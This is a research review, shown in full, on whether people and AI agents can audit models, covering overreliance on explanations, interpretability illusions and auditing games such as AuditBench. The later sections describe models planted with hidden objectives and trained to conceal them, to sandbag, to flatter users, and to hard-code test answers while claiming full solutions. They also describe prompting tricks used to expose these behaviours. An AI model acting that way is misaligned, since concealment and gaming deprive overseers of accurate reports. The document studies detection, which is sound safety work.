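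Researchers tested the idea with mazes. An AI suggested which exit a maze led to, and was right 80% of the time. Half of the 340 people in the first study also saw its proposed path highlighted. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall. Highlighting made no clear difference in small or medium mazes, which people could solve fairly easily themselves. In the largest mazes, which were 50 by 50 squares, it clearly reduced overreliance and made people's decisions more accurate. The estimated reduction in overreliance was 1.74 on the statistical model's scale, with a 95% interval from 0.89 to 2.76.

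In their other experiments, making explanations easier to follow reduced overreliance further, and paying more for correct answers also reduced it. In a medium maze, a path written out as "left, up, right, up" didn't reduce overreliance, although it contained the same information as the highlighted path.

This is the best result in favour of explanations, but it depends on how easy the explanation is to check. Anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong, so checking the explanation also checks the answer. Most readable parts of an alignment method can't be checked this way. A helpfulness score that responds to length, or a concept with leakage, can look normal. To check either one, a person has to go back to the answers and run a test, though the label may help her choose which test to run.

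The cost-of-checking account also implies that people who use a good model all day have little reason to look closely for its rare faults. If the assistant in the example is wrong once in 100 answers, checking an answer is worth half a cent, so even the cheaper explanation isn't worth reading. This is one argument for giving the job of checking to somebody else.

Checking AI output already takes a lot of time. *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses* (2026) cites an experiment in which programmers spent 22.4% of their sessions thinking about and verifying suggestions from the coding assistant Copilot. One respondent in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) complained that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI."

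Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before the explanation appears. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite an earlier study in which such designs reduced overreliance, but participants also accepted fewer correct suggestions. Participants liked and trusted the most effective designs least.

### Critiques that name an error

A critique can make checking faster by showing where to look. The claim "the second equation drops a minus sign" takes a moment to verify, whereas checking a general argument that a proof is wrong may take as long as reading the proof. The warning in the apartment experiment also showed people where to look.

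AI critics are now good enough to supply many such pointers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) planted 100 errors in ten papers. The best single model, GPT-5.5, found 71, and all the systems together found 93. But the more successful systems also tended to raise more issues overall, and somebody has to read them all. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from Nature journals. AI reviewers raised more significant points than the best human reviewer, but only about 82% to 86% of their points were correct, against a human figure of 92.3%, so roughly one AI criticism in six was wrong.

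These two studies measured the critics, not the people who might use them. A critique could mislead its reader as a justification can, by supplying the conclusion along with the evidence. In a small trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people read the same AI critique of a paper and then rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The narrower spread may mean nothing with only four people and one paper, but the study rightly treats anchoring as an open question.

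Experts who notice an error may also fail to act on it. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI judge that rates teaching videos. In a test, experts reviewed its ratings without knowing that some contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct ratings, so they could distinguish the two fairly well. But they revised only 21% of their own ratings where the AI was wrong, compared with 17% where it was right. The data scientists who distrusted a model but still thought it ready for use behaved similarly, as did the quality testers who saw heat maps in the wrong place. An audit that relies on people to notice faults also needs a rule for what to do when they notice one.

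### How far lay people stand in for auditors

Most participants in these experiments were members of the public working for a few dollars. Professional auditors have more time, more knowledge and more at stake, so they should check more carefully if people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. Irons and colleagues expect that professional data curators might be less willing to accept an AI's explanation. Kaur and colleagues found that experienced data scientists were less inclined to approve a model when its charts were nonsense.

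However, even experts miss many errors. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study still missed most of the faults in the data, and the experts who reviewed teaching videos missed more than half of the planted errors. In *Trust Me on This* (2026), a study of answers that a language model generated from retrieved documents, some participants ignored the explanations because they felt confident in what they already knew.

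Lay people may also notice things that professionals miss. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which people with disabilities found stereotypes in AI-generated images, such as disabled people shown as sad and lonely. Deng and colleagues built a system to support this kind of audit and had 45 people use it for three weeks on the image generator Stable Diffusion. Participants looked only at the images. Nobody did the same audit without the system, so the study can't show whether the system helped people find more problems.

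The difference in tasks may matter more than the difference in people. Participants who judge a fixed set of answers can't try a new input when something looks odd, but an auditor can. She is also looking for a pattern across many answers rather than a single mistake. She could pad an answer to see whether its score rises, or ask a model to price an apartment with six bathrooms. A readable part that suggests a good test may be useful to her even if it would mislead someone who only has to accept or reject the next answer.

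## Why do readable explanations make people overrate their understanding?

People overrate what they have learned from a readable explanation partly because they mistake knowing the names of a system's parts for knowing how the parts work. The explanation itself can also give even a careful reader a false belief about the model. Researchers have found convincing patterns in directions they picked at random, and even in untrained models.

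### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people overestimate how well they understand everyday mechanisms, a tendency the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their experiments, in which participants rated from 1 to 7 how well they understood 48 things, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. When they rated themselves again, their ratings fell. People overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.

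People who can name and describe the main parts of a system often assume that they understand the whole, according to Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* This proposed cause applies directly to models with named parts. Another proposed cause is that people confuse what a device does with how it does it. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works but only wants to know how to pair it with a phone.

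When people rate their own understanding lower after trying to explain something, the drop doesn't show what they failed to understand. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, 2023) found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also lowers the rating, so part of the drop may be a general loss of confidence. A test with right and wrong answers is more informative about what they don't understand.

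Chromik and colleagues added such a test. Their participants played lenders choosing whom to fund, with help from a model that estimated each borrower's risk of default from seven facts, including credit history and number of dependents. The SHAP tool shaded each fact red if it had raised the estimate and blue if it had lowered it. Forty people took part with a moderator present, and 107 crowd workers took part alone. They explored the shaded tables, wrote out how the model worked, answered eight questions about what it would predict for particular borrowers, and then saw their results. Their average ratings of their own understanding, from 1 to 7, were:

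| Stage | With a moderator | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Before any explanation | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing out how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering the questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

A rating of 4 meant knowing which inputs mattered more than others. On average, the moderated group answered 2.85 of the eight questions correctly and the crowd workers 2.66, compared with 1.86 for guessing. Both groups had learned something, but less than they thought. The crowd workers ended up rating their understanding lower than they had before seeing any explanation. Everyone saw explanations before answering the questions, so the study can't show how much of the small advantage over guessing came from the explanations.

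Only the moderated group clearly lowered their ratings of their own understanding after writing out how the model worked, which took them about 11 minutes. The crowd workers spent about 7 minutes on it and stayed confident until they saw their results. Asking auditors to describe a model may therefore reveal little about how well they understand it unless they put a lot of effort into the description.

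### Explanations with no content

An explanation can raise people's confidence without telling them anything. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) bases this idea on an experiment at a library copier. When a stranger with a few pages asked to go first, 60% of people agreed. When the stranger added "because I have to make copies", 93% agreed, almost as many as when the stranger gave a real reason.

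Eiband and colleagues gave 30 people an app that recommended meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. At lunch, the app recommended a salad. Some participants saw real explanations, and others saw empty ones such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

| Explanations | Felt they understood the algorithm | Trusted the algorithm | Chose the salad |
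|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Empty | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Real | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people per group, these figures are only suggestive. One of the empty explanations also included a claim that the recommended meal would give the best result, which is at least a weak reason to choose the salad.

Other studies suggest the opposite. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with explanations that sounded plausible but didn't reflect how it worked. Empty explanations can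 make people feel that they understand, but not reliably.

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued that scientists, too, may think they understand more than they do when they rely on AI. They warned that scientists may believe they are exploring every hypothesis when they are exploring only those that their AI tools can test. An auditor could make the same mistake by assuming that a list of named features covers everything that might be wrong with a model. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also think they know things that they could easily get from a search engine or an AI.

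### One direction, several meanings

An explanation can also mislead careful readers. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied single neurons (individual entries in the activation) in BERT, an early language model from Google, by looking at the ten sentences that activated each neuron most strongly. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with dates and described events, and in those from novels, characters took things out of pockets, coats and briefcases. Someone who had looked only at the Quora sentences would have had good reason to label the neuron "song meanings".

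The problem was general. Two annotators both saw a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but the neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. The annotators also both saw a pattern for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions. They agreed on a pattern in only 4 of 29 random sets of sentences, so they weren't simply seeing patterns everywhere.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace much of this to the way BERT arranges sentences. It places similar sentences near one another, so the sentences in a dataset that lie furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and therefore alike. A clear pattern among them is weak evidence that the model uses that direction. The researchers recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. They also found some directions along which particular words became steadily more or less common, so some of the apparent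 meanings were real.

### Does changing the model settle the matter?

Researchers often try to confirm an interpretation by changing the activation and watching the output. In activation patching, they run a model on one prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", but replace part of the activation with its value from another prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the model now answers "Paris", the replaced part seems to carry the landmark's location. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that this reasoning can fail when researchers replace only the part of the activation that lies along one direction.

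Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x to its output. Its three hidden values are x, 0 and x, and its output is 0 times the first plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The output comes entirely from the third value, because the first is multiplied by 0 and the second is always 0.

Suppose a researcher patches from input 5 into input 1 along a direction that combines the first two hidden values equally. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 0 + 4 + 1 = 5, as if she had replaced the input. This happens because the patch turns a difference in the first value, which the output ignores, into a change in the second, which is normally dormant. Since the output matches, she might mistakenly conclude that this direction carries x.

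Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 Small. The task was to work out from a sentence about Mary and John that John was giving a bottle of milk to Mary. Patching one direction in one part of the model reduced its preference for "Mary" by 46.7%, measured in log-odds. Replacing that part's whole activation, which includes this direction, slightly strengthened the preference instead. When the researchers removed the piece of the direction that can't affect the output, the reduction shrank to 13.5%. Patching a direction elsewhere in the model reduced the preference by 140.7%, enough to make the model favour "John", and still reduced it by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

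In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They applied the check to the third hidden value in the copying network, which both sides agree carries the number. The patched output fell from 5 to 1.8, so the correct answer would fail the check. Wu and colleagues also point out that patching the suspicious direction in GPT-2 made the model name the wrong person only 4.2% of the time. They regard this as a failure to find anything, since the comparable figure in one of their own studies was around 85%.

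The reply shows that researchers can't rely on this check alone. It is less convincing about GPT-2, because the result of replacing the whole activation doesn't depend on the check. Makelov and colleagues concede that the model might contain two directions that both carry the information and normally cancel out, but they think this is unlikely. The output changes either way, so a developer who only wants to steer a model can ignore the dispute. But it matters to an auditor who wants to know why a model gave an answer, because being able to change the answer through a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

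### Do SAEs beat random baselines?

Researchers expected SAE features to be more trustworthy than single neurons. They judge a feature partly by how well its label predicts which passages will activate it. Two teams have tested whether this score distinguishes learned features from random ones.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models whose parameters they had randomized. Such a model has learned nothing, yet in many settings the labels for its features scored about as well as those for the trained model, especially when the models were large. The labels were probably describing patterns in the text that remain after it passes through a random network. The scores didn't reflect a difference in the features themselves. Features in the random models tended to respond to one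 or a few particular tokens, while those in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range, which suggests more abstract concepts.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model but restricted the sparse autoencoder (SAE), giving each feature a random direction that training could move by at most about 37 degrees. On Gemma-2-2B, labels for these features were correct for 87% of passages, compared with 90% for an ordinary SAE. On a test of editing one fact about a city without disturbing others, the restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72.

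This near-tie is less damaging than it sounds. A direction that has moved 37 degrees can owe 36% of its squared length to training, so there is still considerable room for learning. When the researchers fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of the evaluation methods rather than a verdict against SAEs.

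In their other experiment, which should worry auditors more, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features and counted how many each SAE recovered. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, three of four SAE designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. If SAEs behave this way on real models, they may have no feature for a rare fault, and an auditor reading the labels couldn't tell that it was missing.

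*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a general safeguard: apply the same method to many randomised versions of the model, and accept an explanation only if it fits better than those found for the randomised versions. The title refers to a scan of a dead salmon that appeared to show brain activity.

### What a label score measures

The wrong kind of label can also get a high score. Parkhamchuk and Payne examined labels that a language model wrote, using the standard labelling tool Delphi, for 50 features of Gemma-2-2B. They judged that 19 (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the feature seemed to be about the model's next word. Two were factually wrong, and three were too unclear or wordy to be useful.

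They then built an AI agent that could test its guesses, and asked human experts to write labels for comparison. They summarise the results as 58% for the experts, 82% for the agent and 84% for Delphi. However, the experts' figure comes from one kind of question and the other two are averages over three scores. The full results for 27 features were:

| Label written by | Which passages activate the feature | Which tokens activate it | Text-embedding score | Average |
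|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |

The experts did worst on every measure. A language model makes the predictions behind the first two scores, so labels that the model can apply easily score higher. One expert wrote that a feature responds to "so" or "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and to "to" in "to date". That label scored 59% on passages, while Delphi's simpler label, the phrase "so far", scored 97.5%. Another expert worked out that a feature anticipates a next word related to applications. That label scored 55%, compared with 85.5% for Delphi's description of the input, although the expert's label is more useful to someone who wants to know what the feature does.

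Parkhamchuk and Payne conclude that the experts' labels were better and that the scoring penalised the qualifications in them. They may be right, but they judged quality by their own five criteria, which the experts had set out to satisfy. Nobody tested whether readers of the experts' labels could predict the model's behaviour better. The study also covered only 27 features in one layer of a small model. Its clearest finding is that a simple script, which tried several labelling strategies and kept the highest-scoring result, outscored both Delphi and the agent. The agent once made 45 attempts at rewording a label to gain two percentage points.

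Efforts to improve labels face the same difficulty. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, run them through the model and revise the label. In one case, the agent corrected a label that described expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting, after finding that the feature responds to informal French. A revised label ranked first for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model wrote the labels.

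Those percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. The ranking compared up to four of the agent's revisions with a single original label. With four revisions, if all five labels were equally good, a revision would rank first 80% of the time by chance. The ranking also used the same measures that guided the revisions. However, the agent reports several competing labels when no single one fits, which should reduce overconfidence.

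*SAEExplainer* (2026) trains a model specifically to write labels. Its results varied little across four training runs, which shows that the method is consistent but not that the labels are accurate. Tools that turn an activation into whole sentences can also invent details.

### Predicting before looking

Asking people to predict what a model will do in a new case tests whether they understand it or only feel that they do. They need to predict before seeing the result, because people can find a pattern in almost any result afterwards. If someone who had labelled neuron 221 "song meanings" had written down which Wikipedia sentences would activate it most, the dates in the sentences that actually did would have shown the mistake at once. *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* (Heck, 2026) recommends preregistration to scientists for a similar purpose: they record their predictions and planned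 analysis before they see the data.

Label scores test predictions about when a feature is active, but an auditor needs to predict behaviour. Before turning up a feature labelled "legal terminology", for example, she could write down how the answers to ten new prompts will change and which other behaviours will stay the same. Comparing her predictions with those of someone who hasn't seen the label would show whether the label helped. When the test changes the input instead of the feature, researchers call it counterfactual simulatability. An explanation passes if it helps a reader predict how the model's answer will change. Even with an explanation that passes, the reader may not catch the model's faults, as the apartment-pricing experiments showed.

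## Do auditors who can read a model's internals find more planted problems?

Auditors who can read a model's internals find some planted problems that they would otherwise miss. In the largest comparison so far, though, AI auditors did better with tools that sent the model many varied prompts than with tools that read its activations. The evidence comes from auditing games, in which experimenters plant a fault in a model and can compare auditors' success rates with and without each tool. Black-box tools use only the model's input and output text, while white-box tools read or change the activations in between.

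### Four human teams and a hidden objective

In the first blind game, in 2025, Anthropic asked four teams of people to investigate a version of its Claude 3.5 Haiku model that had a hidden objective. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how the experimenters built it. They first trained the model on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, but others could hurt people, such as a dislike of answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The experimenters then trained the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. The hidden objective was to please a flawed reward model, and behaviors such as adding chocolate to an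 omelette were symptoms of it.

Three of the four teams found the objective. Even if those three had access to the model's internals and training data and the fourth had neither, this would be weak evidence for white-box tools. If access made no difference, the one team to fail would still be the team without access one time in four, so an exact test gives p = 0.25. The result also couldn't show which kind of access had helped, because the three successful teams would have had both.

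The planted problem also showed up in the model's text output. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports two techniques that exposed it in the original model. Reward-model biases were mentioned in 1.2% of results when auditors had the model write the user's next message instead of its own, and in 11.4% when they had it continue a third-person description of "the assistant".

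Both tricks failed almost completely on the replication, which was built on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and revealed its secret less readily. The researchers then examined the model's internals with an SAE that had not been trained on the invented documents. They found a feature that was active when the model exploited biases as different as adding needless decimal places and recommending films. In the original Llama model, that feature responds mainly to technical and scientific text, including chemistry terms, so a label based on that text would be unlikely to make an auditor think of reward models. The researchers say they don't know whether finding the feature would have helped a team, since they didn't run a game.

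Auditors did worse in a second human game. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team examined ten models, some of which deliberately underperformed on tests. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that none of ten detection methods, including prompting and reading activations, reliably identified those models. The game's experimenters had only one team and ten models, too few to estimate detection rates. They also warn that a method that works once people know the answer might not have won the game for the auditors.

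### AI agents replay the game

People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh repeatedly. In July 2025 Anthropic reported on an agent that could chat with the Haiku model, search its training data and read its SAE features. Working alone under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden objective in 13% of runs. It tended to fix on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

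Pooling several investigations can raise the chance of success without improving any one of them. Four independent runs with a 13% chance each have a 43% chance of at least one success, but the right answer still has to be identified among the wrong ones. The researchers developed the agent on this same game, so it may do worse in other settings.

More importantly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recount that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented Oxford documents, but failed with one trained on data that excluded them. An SAE forms features for content that recurs in its training data, so one trained on many passages about reward-model bias can have a feature for it. An agent that looks up the passages behind that feature finds the incriminating documents. The SAE may therefore have worked as an indirect way to search the training data.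 This would not help an auditor who lacks the documents, and would add little for one who can already search them directly.

### AuditBench

Testing a tool on a single model can't show how well it works in general. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some of the models flatter every user, and others subtly favour Russia's interests when discussing policy. Still others, given an impossible programming problem, write code that returns the expected test answers and present it as a full solution.

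The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which demonstrated the behaviour, and others on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the behaviour had appeared. Many of the models then described their behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report in their March 2026 account of the benchmark that models trained on documents did so on about 51% of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9%.

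To make auditing harder, every model was also trained not to confess, by one of two methods. The weaker method trained the model on answers rewritten to remove the confession. The stronger method, KTO, also trained it away from the original confessing answers. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most set-ups it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

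Three of the black-box tools bypass the model's usual behavior as an assistant. With prefilling, the agent writes the opening words of the model's answer. With user sampling, it has the model write the user's message. With text completion, it has the model continue raw text outside any conversation. Each tool also came in a "scaffolded" version, in which a second language model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts and the agent receives all the results at once.

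| What the agent had | Planted behaviour found |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The scaffolded tools improved results by 16 to 22 points, while the tools without scaffolding made no improvement. The gain therefore came from having someone else write a large and varied set of prompts.

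There were five white-box tools: a list of active SAE features, an activation oracle (a language model that answers questions about activations), the logit lens, which shows what words a middle layer is leaning towards, and two kinds of steering. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the target:

| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change with a white-box tool |
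|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

On the easiest models (first row), white-box tools raised success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the two harder groups at the bottom, agents did better without them. The changes across the four groups almost cancel out, so the tools made practically no difference on average. That average includes honesty steering, which seriously hurt performance. Without it, the other four tools average about 3 points above chat alone. Activation oracles and the second kind of steering, which pushes the model towards confessing, did best. SAEs and the logit lens gave little benefit on any group.

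Black-box tools also helped little on the hardest models. On those that the stronger method had trained on conversations, 9 of 12 tools did worse than chat alone, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 points. Scaffolded text completion reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but it produced large gains only on models trained on documents. This tool has a model continue a text, and those models had learned their behaviour from texts that described it.

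Every AuditBench model has a planted fault, and wrong guesses aren't penalised as long as one of the agent's ten guesses is right. This scoring favours tools that make the agent spread its guesses more widely. A tool could score higher for that reason alone, and without a false-alarm rate, it is hard to tell whether this happened.

### The case for SAEs, and a better black-box tool

AuditBench does include a case in which reading named features clearly helped. The model was planted with scepticism towards AI regulation, which it expresses only when someone brings up specific legislation. On one of the easiest models, the agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 with the list of SAE features. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governmental systems, which prompted the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed.

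But Sheshadri and colleagues chose the case to illustrate a success, and other tools did better on the same model. Auditors succeeded 14 times out of 16 with the activation oracle, and 15 times out of 16 with both scaffolded prefilling and scaffolded text completion, each used separately.

In the other example, a model gives nothing but praise to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this by chatting, and no white-box tool helped. With scaffolded user sampling, which has the model write the user's side of a conversation, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on a model trained on documents and 14 of 16 on one trained on conversations. The model kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. The agent noticed this and compared how the model treated people from different AI companies.

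### Why useful evidence went to waste

Some tools produced good evidence that the agent didn't turn into a correct answer. The agent often barely used the tools it had. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, it never called it. When it had prefilling, it often prefilled words the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding helps by taking over the work of using the tools.

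Tools also distracted the agent. A model steered towards honesty often reports faults it doesn't have, and the agent then spends its time on false leads. Petri, an automated tester that puts a model through scripted scenarios, had a similar effect. Agents that read its summaries questioned the model themselves about a third as often as agents that had only chat. They found deference to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for chat alone, but they found concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Overall, Petri lowered the success rate to 30.9%.

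Relevant evidence helps only if it leads the auditor to the right hypothesis. For the model that cheats on programming tests, the SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. That is a strong clue to anyone who already knows the answer, but the agent took it as a reason to ask ordinary coding questions and never tried an impossible one. Agents also misread black-box evidence. Petri's summaries described a model that grew more enthusiastic as a conversation went on, and agents interpreted this as flattery.

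The design of the white-box tools may have made this worse. The SAE, the logit lens and the oracle each returned a fixed report on 50 general prompts. If the agent saw something odd in its own conversation with the model, it couldn't run the tool on that conversation. The scaffolded tools accepted a hint about what to try next, so part of the gap between the two kinds of tool could come from who controlled the prompts. A stronger agent might also waste less, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the choice of scaffolding to matter less as agents improve.

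### Problems in the planting

The current results replace an earlier set from March 2026. After publishing those, the researchers had a language model scan 11,060 audit transcripts for faults that nobody had planted. By reading what the models wrote, it found one fault that the researchers could reproduce. Some models finished their answer and then wrote the user's reply, because about 11% of the examples in the data for the stronger training method mistakenly presented a user's message as the correct answer. The researchers fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment.

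A planted behaviour can also be too weak to find. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models based on the smaller Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour in more than half its answers to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified Qwen. Only 7 passed. The main AuditBench results come from the Llama versions, which all showed their behaviour more than the original model did. Still, some audits may fail more because of the target model than because of the auditor's tools.

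### Asking questions about an activation

SAE features come with short labels, and an agent has to work out what a list of them means. Newer white-box tools produce whole sentences. One is the activation oracle, a language model that Anthropic trains to accept another model's activations as part of its prompt. The training uses three kinds of question. Some are about instructions the target model had received, such as an order to talk like a pirate. Some are yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone is positive. The rest ask for the words just before or after the point where the activation came from. This last kind needs no human labels, so researchers can make as many as they like.

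In one test, researchers trained a model to hint at a secret word but never say it. They then gave the oracle an activation from that model and asked, "What is the secret word?" Oracles matched or beat the best earlier method on three of four auditing tasks like this one, even though they were trained on the original model rather than the altered copy being audited. On the fourth task, plain prompting worked better.

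An oracle answers only the questions an auditor thinks to ask, and it may work out an answer that the target model never reached. Suppose the target model represents several clues that a user is Irish, but not the conclusion. An oracle could infer that the user is Irish and report this as the model's belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that simple rewording of a question moved their oracles' scores by up to 10% in either direction. When they asked one oracle about a request to bypass electronic locks, it made up an explanation about memorable brand names.

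White-box tools do best when the auditor has a copy of the model from before the fault appeared. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested several tools on models that had become broadly misaligned after training on something narrow, such as bad medical advice. A method that compares activations before and after that training did best on average. Agents with tools that put activations into words came next and scored well above an agent that had only text, so reading internals clearly helped. The benefit is harder to demonstrate in tests where the auditor has to extract a secret. *Pando* (2026) points out that strong black-box methods can do so well on these tests that nobody can tell what the internals added.

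### How a natural-language autoencoder is trained

A natural-language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation without needing a question. It uses two language models. The verbaliser writes a description of the activation, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. Training minimises the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation and ĥ is the rebuilt one. The idea is that if the reconstructor can recover the activation, the description must contain much of what the activation encodes.

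Both models start as copies of the model under study. At first the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never been trained to treat an activation as a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start by having Claude read passages and write a few short paragraphs about what a language model would probably be thinking about at the end of each one. The verbaliser learns to produce these paragraphs from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the paragraphs.

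The verbaliser and the reconstructor then train together. The verbaliser writes descriptions of activations, and the reconstructor turns each description back into an activation. Training makes the verbaliser more likely to write descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors, and it adjusts the reconstructor to reduce those errors.

The researchers score reconstructions by dividing their average error by the error from always guessing the average activation, then subtracting the result from 1. A score of 0 means the description was no help, 0.7 means the error is 30% of what guessing the average would give, and 1 means a perfect reconstruction. The initial training brings an NLA's score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the joint training brings it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

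This objective doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, using odd phrases to stand for things a human reader couldn't guess. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing did get worse as training went on.

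### Invented details

False claims about the text were common in NLA descriptions, and further training didn't make them rarer. For example, one description of a passage about Korean historical records falsely stated that the passage mentioned a particular chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject, and claims about its general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. A claim was also more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur.

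That advice is based on claims about the text, which anyone can check by reading it. An auditor cares more about claims that the model suspects or intends something, which she can't check against any text. The rules of thumb may also work for those claims, but the study doesn't test whether they do.

Good reconstruction doesn't settle the question either, because a description might identify an activation without explaining it, as a fingerprint identifies a person without describing them. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an early system whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple probes were better at classifying the same activations. The title of another critique, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), summarizes this objection.

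A description could also be a guess based on the surrounding text. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied NLAs to models trained to hint at the words "moon", "ship" or "snow" without saying them. The descriptions named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, which is impressive given that the NLAs had not been retrained for these models. But after a hint about something bright that circles the Earth, a good guesser would say "moon" without knowing what the model was hiding.

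Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether better reconstruction makes an NLA more useful. They trained NLAs on the small model Qwen3-8B for 500 rounds. Every measure of usefulness improved over the first 100 rounds. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at revealing the period in which a book was written and the method behind a mathematical answer. Details that matter to an auditor may do little to improve reconstruction.

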